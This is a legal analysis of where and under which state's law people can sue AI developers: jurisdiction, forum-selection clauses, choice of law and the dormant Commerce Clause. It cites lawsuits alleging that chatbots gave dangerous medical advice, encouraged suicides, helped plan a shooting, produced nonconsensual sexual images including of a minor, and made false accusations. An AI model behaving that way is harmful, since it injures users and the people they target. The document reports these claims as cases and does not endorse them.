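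Filing in a California state court lets an out-of-state plaintiff stay in state court, which can be a big advantage. A federal jury has to be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, while nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case in California state court. Federal judges also tend to demand more factual detail at the start of a case, before the plaintiff has seen the company's internal documents.

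The protection against removal to federal court has gaps. Some federal appeals courts allow a defendant to remove a case before being formally served. A defendant can also remove a case that raises a question of federal law, whatever the defendant's home state. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with a suit by Florida's attorney general, and the state asked the federal court to send the case back, as Rinkerman recounts.

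Suing in California also has practical advantages. A court there can order employees who live in the state to testify at trial, and executives who live there can't dispute the court's power over them. In the Character.AI case in Florida, the company's founders disputed that court's jurisdiction. The judge refused to dismiss them for now and gave the plaintiff 90 days to gather evidence on the question. After *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, plaintiffs from many states who want to sue together usually have to do so in a company's home state.

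Rinkerman counted seven suits in California state courts in 2025 that blamed OpenAI for users' suicides. A Florida pastor also sued OpenAI there, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His case closely resembles that of the woman in Georgia, and he could presumably have sued in Florida.

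Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother also sued in California state court over her daughter's death. If she wins, she won't have to persuade a California court to enforce a Canadian judgment. But the court might put her suit on hold. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the California Supreme Court did this to suits by Norwegian and Swedish families against a California maker of heart valves, because Scandinavian courts were better placed to hear them.

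Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in the state where the harm occurred, filing in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026 over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She represents the estate of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, and accuses OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product that helped the gunman plan the attack. She also sued the gunman, over whom a California court would have no power because he did everything in Florida. Chabba lived in South Carolina, but under *Walden* that alone would not let his family sue OpenAI there. OpenAI has asked the Florida court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

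### Clauses that choose the court in advance

A developer that cannot dispute a court's power over it can try to avoid the court by contract. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced a clause printed on a cruise ticket, so a couple from Washington state had to sue in Florida over a fall on board. *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013) further strengthened such clauses.

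A federal judge considering a transfer ordinarily weighs the convenience of the parties and witnesses and gives some weight to the plaintiff's choice of court. Under *Atlantic Marine*, if there is a valid forum-selection clause, the judge disregards both and considers only public-interest factors, such as how crowded the two courts are, which will rarely defeat the clause. The new court also does not apply the first court's choice-of-law rules, as it otherwise would, and this can matter more than the change of location.

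Courts now routinely enforce forum-selection clauses against users of online services. In March 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey sent a suit against Meta to California because the plaintiff had not shown that the public interest "overwhelmingly" weighed against the transfer (internetcases, *New Jersey court sends OKLegal.com suit against Meta to California*). In *Williams v. X Corp* (2025), a federal judge in the Southern District of Alabama sent a user's suit against the social network X to Texas. A judge in California also sent Texas a suit against X by the AI company Eliza Labs, which had failed to prove "grave inconvenience" (MLex, *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas*, 2025).

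Meta's clause names courts near its headquarters, but since November 2024 X's clause has sent users to the Northern District of Texas, which does not include X's headquarters in Bastrop, Texas. In KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls this "a form of judge shopping". The district's Fort Worth courthouse has only a few judges, so a company that files there can roughly predict who will hear the case. According to Social Media Today, X's newest terms also waive jury trials and class actions and extend those waivers to its corporate affiliates where the law permits. Those affiliates include xAI.

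xAI has pressed these clauses hard. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026 over fake nude images that Grok had made of her. xAI moved her case to federal court, where the judge asked why it should not go to Texas (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026)). xAI also sued her in Texas, arguing that she had broken the terms of service by suing in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). The New York judge ordered the transfer in June and refused in July to delay it while she challenged it in an appeals court (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

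### Two Grok suits that stayed in California

Austin Skaggs, a Californian, sued xAI for allegedly passing his conversations with Grok to third parties. xAI tried and failed to move the privacy suit to Texas. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* notes that both sides agreed the case belonged there if Skaggs had validly accepted Grok's terms of service. In August 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that he had not validly accepted them.

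PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the sign-up page. It had four sign-up buttons, then a line for existing users, then empty space, and at the very bottom a notice in gray type that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. The judge reasoned that a new user picks one button and has no reason to read further. The links were white and the words around them light gray, which she considered a weak contrast. xAI also argued that Skaggs agreed again whenever he sent Grok a message, but the notice on the chat page was far below the box where users type, and its links weren't underlined. She did accept, though, that a regular user with an optional account should expect some terms to apply.

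The ruling gives xAI's users little lasting protection, because the company can easily fix the problem, probably by adding a box that users must tick. The judge distinguished five earlier decisions that had enforced X's or xAI's clauses. In two of them the plaintiffs admitted seeing the terms, and in another the links were blue and sat between the buttons. But people who signed up through the old page may still benefit. In October 2026, another California federal judge adopted Freeman's reasoning about the same page and refused to send a dispute over Grok subscriptions to arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

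Arbitration, a private hearing with no jury before a paid decision-maker, can matter more than the choice between California and Texas. Under *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), companies can generally combine an arbitration clause with a ban on class actions, even where state law would forbid the ban. A user who lost $90 on unwanted renewals is unlikely to pursue the claim alone.

The second suit concerned fake sexual images. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that the lead plaintiff, a South Carolina woman, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. xAI asked the judge to send the case to Texas or pause it during related criminal proceedings. The judge refused both requests in September 2026 (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't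 Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

According to KQED, xAI told the judge that the three plaintiffs with X accounts had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using X, and that three judges in the same district had already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had no screenshots of the pages where they had supposedly agreed and was relying partly on terms it had changed during the lawsuit. One of them had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions.

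### People who never accepted the terms

Nobody alleges that the fourth plaintiff in that suit used X. Her father allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so xAI's clause should not cover her claim. Courts recognize exceptions, for example for someone who claims a benefit under the contract or whose dealings are closely tied to it, but a woman suing over images she never wanted claims no such benefit. Three other victims of images made with Grok filed a separate class action in California in March 2026 (Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*).

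The victims of the Florida State University shooting who are suing OpenAI were also not parties to any contract between the company and the gunman. A forum-selection clause therefore protects a developer more against its own users than against the people they harm.

The results can be odd, however. St. Clair had an X account and admitted having seen the terms, and her case went to Texas even though the harm came from images that other people had asked Grok to make. If someone made the same fake image of two friends and only one of them had an X account, the friends might have to sue in different states.

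Children can often escape terms they accepted, because most states let minors cancel their contracts. A parent who sued OpenAI in October 2026 on behalf of two children in Hawaii argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, according to Bot Mutiny.

Whether a user's arbitration agreement binds the family after the user dies depends on the state. If the woman in Georgia had ticked a box accepting arbitration and then died of her seizure, the agreement would probably bind her family in Georgia. The state's supreme court held in *United Health Services of Georgia v. Norton* (2017) that relatives who sue over a death are bound by the dead person's arbitration agreement. California courts generally treat such a claim as the family's own and don't hold relatives to an agreement they never made, except in some medical malpractice cases.

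## Which state's law the court applies

A court that has power over the company must next decide which state's law governs the dispute, using what lawyers call choice-of-law rules. Each state has its own rules, and a court follows those of the state where it sits, so courts in two states can apply different states' laws to the same injury.

The choice of which state's law applies can decide a case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that products liability is stricter in some states than in others. They also think states may disagree about whether a developer is liable when someone misuses its model, as states already disagree about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

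For the woman in Georgia, the laws of Georgia, California and Delaware differ on three points:

- **Carelessness.** California judges created strict liability for defective products and could extend it to chatbots. Georgia's version is a statute about "personal property sold as new property", which is an awkward description of a chatbot subscription. Delaware doesn't recognize strict liability for goods that a company sells.
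- **Her share of the blame.** She stopped taking her medicine without asking a doctor. California law would reduce her damages by her share of the fault, however large it was. Georgia law gives her nothing if she was 50% or more responsible, and Delaware law gives her nothing if she was more than 50% responsible.
- **Punitive damages.** Georgia caps them at $250,000 in most cases. There is no cap in products liability cases, but three quarters of the award goes to the state. California and Delaware have no general cap, and the plaintiff keeps the money.

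If a jury valued her injuries at $400,000 and found her 50% responsible, she would receive $200,000 under California or Delaware law and nothing under Georgia law. At 60%, she would receive $160,000 under California law and nothing under Delaware or Georgia law.

### Georgia: the place of the injury

Georgia is one of about ten states, most of them in the South, that still use the oldest method in injury cases. The court applies the law of the state where the injury happened, even if the defendant made its mistake elsewhere. It applies its own state's law to procedure, including most time limits for suing. In *Dowis v. Mud Slingers* (2005), Georgia's supreme court refused to adopt a newer method and, according to Apolinsky and Van Detta, left any change to the legislature.

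Georgia also treats other states' judge-made law in an unusual way, as the state Supreme Court's decision in *Coon v. The Medical Center, Inc.* (2017) shows. Amanda Coon, who lived in Alabama, gave birth to a stillborn daughter at a Georgia hospital. The staff mixed up the identification tags, and her family buried another baby in Alabama. Coon later learned of the mistake by telephone. Alabama's courts let people sue over the emotional distress such a mistake causes, but Georgia's courts require a physical injury.

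Coon sued in Georgia and argued that she had suffered her distress in Alabama, but she lost. Georgia courts follow another state's statutes and that state's decisions interpreting them, but where there is no statute, they apply the common law as Georgia's courts understand it. The rule dates from the nineteenth century, when judges believed that there was only one common law and that courts could be right or wrong about it. The justices conceded that the rule might "seem anachronistic" today but kept it. They left open whether it covers states not formed from the original thirteen colonies, such as California.

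The place of injury therefore matters less in Georgia than it seems to. If the woman had broken her hip while visiting her sister in Alabama, a Georgia court would say that Alabama law governed and then apply Georgia's version of negligence law. If she had died there, the result could differ, because wrongful death claims come from statutes. In *Auld v. Forbes* (2020), which concerned a death in Belize, the Supreme Court of Georgia held that Belize's one-year time limit applied unless it offended Georgia's public policy.

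That public policy exception also favours Georgia law. Apolinsky and Van Detta argue that Georgia's courts have been quick to use it when another state's law would hurt a Georgia party.

### Delaware: the most significant relationship

Delaware, like roughly half the states, follows the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1971. Under Section 145, the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the events and the parties. It decides this separately for each disputed issue and considers four contacts:

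- where the injury happened;
- where the conduct that caused it happened;
- where the parties live, are incorporated and do business;
- where any relationship between them is centred.

Section 6 requires the court to weigh the contacts, not just count them, in light of seven considerations: the needs of the interstate system, the policies of the court's own state, the policies and interests of the other states, the parties' justified expectations, the aims of the field of law, certainty and uniformity, and ease of application. Judges can reach almost any result with this list, so much of the guidance comes from the more specific sections. Under Section 146, the law of the place of injury governs a personal injury claim unless another state has a more significant relationship on the particular issue.

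In libel cases, the presumption favors the law of the plaintiff's home state, because a person's reputation usually suffers most there. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sued Fox News in Delaware over a broadcast that accused him of lying about a phone call with President Trump. In *Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court applied California's libel law and Delaware's procedure. Fox, which has its headquarters in New York, argued that California judges should interpret California's protections for publishers. The court kept the case because Fox had chosen Delaware as its corporate home and had not shown that a trial there would cause it overwhelming hardship.

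The Delaware Superior Court also has a libel case against an AI developer, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robert Starbuck, an activist from Tennessee, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely told users that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued for Tennessee law, which would require him to show actual harm, whereas Delaware law presumes harm from some kinds of accusation. Google accepted that the two states' laws did not materially differ on whether anyone had received the statements, so the judge relied mainly on Delaware decisions for that issue. Courts generally choose between two laws only when the choice would affect the outcome.

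A third Restatement, still in progress, aims for more definite rules, which should make results easier to predict. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws*, members approved the chapter on torts in 2023, subject to an amendment to one section, and courts may already cite it as the institute's position. Members approved chapters on contracts, agency and business organizations in May 2026, according to the American Law Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026). Delaware's courts would still have to decide whether to adopt the new Restatement.

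### California: whose interests would suffer more

California courts consider the purpose of each state's law. The California Supreme Court set out the steps of this analysis in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), in which brokers in Atlanta recorded phone calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia lets one party to a call record it, while California requires everyone's consent.

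The court first asks whether the states' laws differ on the issue. If they do, it asks whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law to the facts. If only one does, that state's law applies. If both do, the court applies the law of the state whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied, a test known as comparative impairment. In *Kearney*, California's interest in its residents' privacy would have suffered more. Brokers in Georgia could obey California law without breaking Georgia law by telling clients about the recording.

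The second step often favours plaintiffs suing California companies. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a man from Mexico died in a California crash while riding in a car driven by his cousin, a California resident, and his family sued there. Mexican law limited the damages, but the court applied California law because it saw no reason for Mexico to want to protect defendants who weren't Mexican.

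In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), by contrast, the California Supreme Court applied Oklahoma law to a California resident's claim against a New York company. William McCann breathed in asbestos from the company's boiler at an Oklahoma refinery in 1957, moved to California, and fell ill in 2005. California law would have let him sue, but Oklahoma law barred claims over improvements to buildings and land after ten years. The court reasoned that a state that limits liability to attract business has an interest in protecting out-of-state companies as well as local ones.

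Wyoming's new shield for AI developers could raise the same problem. If someone planned an attack in Wyoming with a chatbot's help, and the victim sued the developer in California, the developer would cite *McCann*. The victim would answer that the developer made its decisions in California, whereas McCann's exposure happened in Oklahoma. The developer would have an easier argument in a Georgia court, because the injury happened in Wyoming and Georgia follows other states' statutes.

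The real case closest to the epilepsy example is that of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia who died by suicide in June 2025. His father sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The father's claims, listed in Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, include strict liability, negligence, aiding suicide and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a mother from New Brunswick, Canada, also relies on that law. Plaintiffs can use a California statute this way only if it reaches events outside California, as the Oracle instructors' case shows, and California's choice-of-law method does not select another state's law. Their negligence claims have to meet only the second condition.

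### Different laws for different issues

Both the Restatement and California's method work issue by issue, so a court may apply one state's law to fault and another's to damages. In *Kearney*, for example, the court applied California law to future calls, which allowed an injunction, but refused to award damages for past calls because the brokers could reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

Punitive damages are the most common reason for a split. The place of injury matters most for compensation, but punitive damages are meant to punish the wrongdoer, so the place of the wrongdoing and the company's headquarters matter more. Those two places can be in states with different laws. When an American Airlines jet crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, families sought punitive damages from its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. The company had its headquarters in Missouri, which allowed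 them, and had designed the plane in California, which did not allow them in such cases. In *In re Air Crash Disaster Near Chicago* (1981), a federal appeals court found the two states' interests equally strong, so it applied the law of Illinois, where the plane had crashed and punitive damages were also barred.

Most large AI developers are headquartered in California and make most of their safety decisions there, so a similar tie is unlikely. Georgia's method seldom applies different states' laws to different issues in the same case, because the law of the place of injury governs both fault and damages.

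### The Georgia case in three courts

A Georgia court would apply Georgia law to the whole case because the woman had her seizure and broke her hip at home in Georgia. It would do so even though the company trained the model and wrote its safety rules in California. A federal court in Georgia would apply the same law.

A Delaware judge would compare the laws on each issue and find real differences. Three of the four contacts point mainly to Georgia or are neutral. She was injured in Georgia, lives there, and used the chatbot there. The fourth contact, the company's conduct, points to California. Delaware's only contact is that the company is incorporated there. Section 146 presumes that Georgia law applies, and the argument for California law would have to overcome that presumption. *Bell Helicopter v. Arteaga* (2015) suggests how hard that is. Families of people killed in a crash in Mexico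 sued the Texas manufacturer in Delaware and asked for Texas law, but the Delaware Supreme Court chose Mexican law.

Georgia's rule on shared blame would therefore very probably apply in Delaware too. It is less certain which state's law would govern punitive damages, since she could argue that California, where the company made its choices, has the stronger interest in punishing those choices. If a jury awarded $1 million in punitive damages, she could keep all of it under California law but only roughly $250,000 under Georgia law, because either the cap would apply or the state would take three-quarters.

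**In California,** the court would apply its own law unless the company asked for Georgia's, which it would do if it expected the jury to give her half the blame. She would cite *Hurtado* and argue that Georgia has no interest in protecting a California company from paying a Georgian. The company would cite *McCann* and argue that Georgia's rule protects everyone who does business there. If the court agreed that both states had an interest, it would have to compare those interests. She could say that California has an interest in deterring carelessness at companies within its borders. The company could say that California's rule on shared blame mainly protects Californians, and she isn't one. Her argument seems slightly better to me on shared blame and considerably better on punitive damages, but a careful judge could decide either way.

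| Court | Method | Law on her share of the blame | Law on punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, state or federal | Place of injury | Georgia | Georgia |
| Delaware, state or federal | Most significant relationship | Georgia, very probably | Georgia or California |
| California, state or federal | Comparison of interests | Uncertain, perhaps California | California, probably |

Suing in Delaware instead of Georgia would change the judge, the jury and the procedure but probably not the rules on compensation. Suing in California might change those rules too. All three states give her two years to sue.

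### Federal courts and transferred cases

In these cases, a federal court must use the choice-of-law method of the state where it sits, as the Supreme Court held in *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941). Otherwise a plaintiff could get a different law by filing in federal court instead of state court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, for example, used Delaware's method in a libel case in which the parties disagreed about whether Virginia or Delaware law applied. Federal courts in Georgia must therefore follow the rule in *Coon*. In a 2021 contract case, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, remarked that the state's courts "hawkishly apply its common law to the exclusion of every other state".

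After the murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, the mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco and the son's estate sued it in federal court there. Both estates bring claims under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that the federal judge refused in April to put the son's estate's case on hold for the state one. Under *Klaxon*, the federal court must use the same California method as the state court to decide whether California or Connecticut law applies.

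When a federal court transfers a case to another state for convenience, the new court usually applies the law the first court would have applied. In *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), families of people who had died in a plane crash in Boston sued in Pennsylvania. The airline and other defendants wanted the cases moved to Massachusetts, which capped damages for a death at $20,000. The Supreme Court held that if the cases were transferred, the Massachusetts court would have to apply whatever law a Pennsylvania court would have applied.

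*Ferens v. John Deere* (1990) extended this rule to plaintiffs who ask for the transfer themselves. Albert Ferens lost a hand in a harvester in Pennsylvania and missed the state's two-year deadline to sue. He sued in Mississippi, which applied its own six-year deadline to everyone, and then had the case moved to Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let him keep Mississippi's deadline.

Ferens could sue in Mississippi because Deere did business there. Since *Daimler*, that no longer lets people sue a company over an injury in another state, so the tactic now works mainly in a company's home states and in states such as Pennsylvania, where companies that register consent to be sued. The woman in Georgia could still try a version of it by suing in federal court in California. If the company then had the case moved to Georgia, the judge there would have to apply California's comparison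 of interests. But if the first court had no power over the company, lower courts generally hold that the new court does not apply the first court's law.

When a case is transferred under a valid forum-selection clause, the choice-of-law rules of the state where it was filed no longer apply. In *Atlantic Marine*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a plaintiff who sues in the wrong place despite the contract should gain no legal advantage from doing so. A case transferred from California to Texas under xAI's clause is therefore subject to Texas's choice-of-law rules, which follow the Restatement. Because the judge kept Skaggs's privacy suit in California, California's rules still apply to it.

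A court that uses a different method to choose the governing law may still choose the same state's law. If the epilepsy company's terms required the Georgia woman to sue in Texas, a Texas judge would probably still apply Georgia law to her injuries.

### Terms that choose the law

Many terms of service also name the governing law, and the exact wording affects which claims it covers. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms, California law governed "these Terms", while the forum-selection clause covered all claims relating to the terms or the services. X's November 2024 terms were broader, applying Texas law to the terms and to "any dispute that arises between you and us".

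A clause like OpenAI's plainly covers a dispute over a subscription fee, but courts disagree about whether it covers an injury. Georgia's courts read such clauses narrowly. In *Young v. W.S. Badcock* (1996), the Georgia Court of Appeals held that a choice-of-law clause governing the agreement did not cover tort claims. In California, *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court* (1992) held that a similar clause covered all claims arising from the agreement, including torts. *Nedlloyd* involved two shipping businesses, and a court might be more reluctant to apply that reading to a consumer.

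The woman in Georgia might want the choice-of-law clause enforced. If the chatbot company's terms chose California law, she could sue in California and ask the court to apply it, which would let her recover something even if she was mostly to blame. She probably could not use California's chatbot statute that way, because, as the Lyft drivers' case shows, a contract that chooses a state's law also adopts that law's geographic limits.

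Courts can also refuse to apply the chosen law. Under Section 187 of the Restatement, which *Nedlloyd* adopted, a choice-of-law clause fails if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and there is no other reasonable basis for the choice. It also fails if the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of a state with a materially greater interest, provided that state's law would have applied without the clause. A developer based in California can easily meet the relationship test for California law, but it would have more trouble using another state's law to deny a Californian user a protection that California considers fundamental.

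The choice of law is simpler for people who never agreed to the terms. The families suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University have no contract with the company, so the court applies its ordinary method, and a court in any of the three states would start from the fact that the deaths happened in Florida. A method that depends on the place of injury works poorly when the injury happens online. If someone used Grok to put a woman's face into a fake nude image, the injury might have occurred at her home, where she suffers the harm, or where others viewed the image.

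### The constitutional limit and nationwide class actions

The Constitution gives states a lot of freedom to apply their own law. Under *Allstate v. Hague* (1981), a state needs contacts with the dispute that give it a real interest, so that its choice of law is neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair. Ralph Hague, who lived in Wisconsin, died in a motorcycle accident there. His insurance covered three cars for $15,000 each. Minnesota law let his widow add the three amounts together, and Wisconsin law apparently did not. The Supreme Court let Minnesota apply its own law because Hague had worked there, his widow had moved there after the accident, and Allstate did business there.

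The Court found a violation in *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985). About 28,000 people from every state had sued in Kansas over late payments for natural gas. Kansas applied its own law to all of them, although about 97% of the plaintiffs and over 99% of the gas leases had no apparent connection with Kansas. The Court held that Kansas could hear the whole case but could not apply its own law to claims that had no connection with the state.

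*Shutts* makes nationwide class actions much harder. If fifty states' laws govern a class, its members may have too little in common for a single trial. Applying the law of the developer's home state can avoid this problem, because a company that designs its product in California gives California a contact with every user's claim. But California's own choice-of-law method may require the court to apply other states' laws. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), buyers in 44 states claimed that Honda, whose American headquarters is in California, had exaggerated the abilities of an automatic braking system. The Ninth Circuit applied California's three-step method, concluded that each buyer's claim should follow the consumer law of the state where the purchase took place, and vacated the nationwide class certification.

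A Grok user who sued in California on behalf of users everywhere would face the same objection. A clause that chooses one law for every user would help her, since the company could hardly complain that applying a single law was unfair, but the clause would not cover people who never signed up.

The constitutional limit may also matter in Georgia. Suppose a man in Alabama sues the chatbot company in Georgia because the company registered there, and the Georgia court applies Georgia's judge-made law to events that happened entirely in Alabama, on the theory that it is applying Alabama's common law correctly. In *Sun Oil v. Wortman* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a court doesn't violate the Constitution merely by misreading another state's law, but may do so by contradicting clearly established law that a party has pointed out. Coon was treated in a Georgia hospital, but this man would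 have no such connection to the state, and the company would have a good argument if Alabama's courts had clearly ruled its way.

### Whether choosing the court means choosing the law

The choice of court determines the procedure. Delaware's state courts, for example, let a complaint proceed if success is possible, while federal courts require a plausible claim. The choice of court usually determines the time limit for suing too. Kathy Keeton sued *Hustler* for libel in New Hampshire because it was the only state where the time limit, six years, had not run out. In *Sun Oil*, the Supreme Court confirmed that a state may apply its own longer limit even to claims that another state's law governs.

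The choice of court can also determine which state's law applies to the rest of the case in three situations. Georgia courts will usually apply Georgia's version of negligence to a negligence claim from a neighbouring state. A court in any state is likely to use its own law if neither side asks for another. And under a flexible method such as California's, a plaintiff with a real connection to the state has a reasonable chance of having its law applied to issues such as punitive damages.

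For most physical injuries, though, the choice of court doesn't change the law on compensation, because courts usually apply the law of the plaintiff's home state if the injury happened there. Removal to federal court never changes the state's method for choosing which law applies, and if a forum-selection clause sends a Georgia plaintiff to Texas, the court there may still apply Georgia law.

The most favourable court and the most favourable law can also be in different states. If the woman in Georgia had died, Georgia law would let her family recover the full value of her life, measured from her own point of view, while California law would cover only the family's own losses, excluding grief. The family might want a California jury and Georgia's measure of damages. California courts choose the law separately for each issue, so the family could at least ask for both, but the company could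 also ask for Georgia's rule on shared blame in the same trial.

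## When a state law reaches too far: the dormant Commerce Clause

Even if a court decides that Georgia law governs a dispute, the company can argue that the Constitution bars Georgia from applying it. *Hague* and *Shutts* rarely help the company, because they require only a real connection between the state and the dispute. A company that wants to defeat a whole statute is more likely to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts apply even where Congress has not acted, as is the case with AI.

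### Three tests

Courts strike down a state law that favours the state's own businesses over competitors from other states, unless the state can show that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose. In *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935), New York had set a minimum price for milk from its own farmers and barred dealers from selling milk bought more cheaply in Vermont. The Supreme Court refused to let New York enforce the ban, which worked much like a customs duty.

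Courts have also struck down laws that control conduct wholly outside the state. This test comes partly from *Baldwin*, where the Court said that New York had "no power to project its legislation into Vermont". The Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) let a state official review offers to buy up a company's shares, even if the sales took place entirely in other states. Four justices thought that this alone made the law invalid. The Court stated the test most broadly in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required beer shippers from other states to affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in bordering states. The Court objected to the law's practical effect on prices elsewhere and said that judges should also ask what would happen if other states passed similar laws.

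The third test covers laws that treat everyone alike. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. The grower already packed them just across the border in California and would have had to spend $200,000 on a new plant. The Court held that Arizona's interest in the reputation of its melons did not justify that burden.

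The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* (2026) describes the discrimination and *Pike* tests as the two governing principles. It also notes that courts and scholars disagree about whether the rule against controlling out-of-state conduct is a separate test.

These tests can also limit where a company can be sued. In *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio rule that suspended the time limit for suing an out-of-state company unless the company agreed to be sued in Ohio over anything. Justice Alito raised a similar concern in *Mallory*, the railway worker's case, doubting that a state has any legitimate interest in a dispute between outsiders about events elsewhere. If the Court adopted his view, the man in Alabama could no longer sue the chatbot company in Georgia just because it had registered there.

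### The pork case

The most important recent decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023), which considered California's Proposition 12. The measure, approved by about 63% of voters in 2018, bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls so small that they can't lie down, stand up, stretch their legs or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would initially pay most of the cost. The producers estimated that the law would raise farm production costs by 9.2%, but conceded that it treated California's own farmers the same way. The lower courts had dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so the justices had to decide whether the producers' allegations, if true, would amount to a violation of the dormant Commerce Clause.

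All nine justices rejected the producers' main argument, that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch, writing for five of them, read *Baldwin*, *Healy* and a similar case about liquor prices as decisions about protectionism. In each, the state had tried to deprive outsiders of a competitive advantage by tying its own prices to prices in other states. Gorsuch added that many state laws, maybe most, influence behaviour in other states, and gave libel and tort law as examples. So if the woman in Georgia won her negligence case and the company retrained its model for the whole country, that effect outside Georgia would not by itself make the state's law unconstitutional.

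The justices disagreed much more about *Pike*. The same five agreed that most successful *Pike* claims involved either hidden protectionism or state rules on trucks, trains and other transport, but they did not rule out other claims. For their case to proceed, the producers needed five justices to agree both that courts can weigh this law's costs against its benefits and that the complaint described a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

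| Justices | Can courts weigh the costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

Six justices thought courts can do the weighing, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost 5–4, because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

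Gorsuch argued that judges have no legal rule for comparing farmers' higher costs with voters' moral objections to cruelty. If the industry needs a national rule, he wrote, it can ask Congress for one. He also thought the burden was too small to matter. Farmers could give all their pigs more room, keep the pork for California separate, or stop selling there, and other farmers would probably take the business of those who left. He relied on *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), which held that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not any particular firm's way of operating.

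Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed with him only about the burden. She pointed out that courts weigh very different interests against each other in other areas of law. Justice Barrett, by contrast, thought that the alleged costs were pervasive and fell mostly outside California, but that a court could not weigh them without second-guessing the voters' moral judgment.

Chief Justice Roberts focused on the claim that the national pork market is so interconnected that even farmers who didn't want to sell in California would have to comply. He considered this a harm to the market itself, beyond the cost of compliance. He and the justices who joined him would have had the lower court reconsider the *Pike* claim rather than strike down the law.

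Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion that many producers could not afford to leave California, which has 13% of the consumer pork market. Gorsuch replied that if market size mattered, voters in states with small markets would have more power to regulate sales than voters in states with large ones. Kavanaugh also suggested, without deciding, that laws like Proposition 12 might violate other parts of the Constitution, such as the Full Faith and Credit Clause.

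### Horizontal separation of powers

*Ross* did not overrule *Edgar*. In a footnote, Gorsuch wrote that the Illinois law had directly regulated out-of-state sales by people with no connection to Illinois, while Proposition 12 covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. He noted that some scholars see *Edgar* as a case about the horizontal separation of powers, meaning the limits the Constitution places on states in relation to one another. Elsewhere in the opinion, he gave examples of such limits. Georgia cannot exempt Ohio residents' investments from Ohio's taxes, or prosecute an Ohio resident for an act in Ohio that neither caused nor was intended to cause harm in Georgia.

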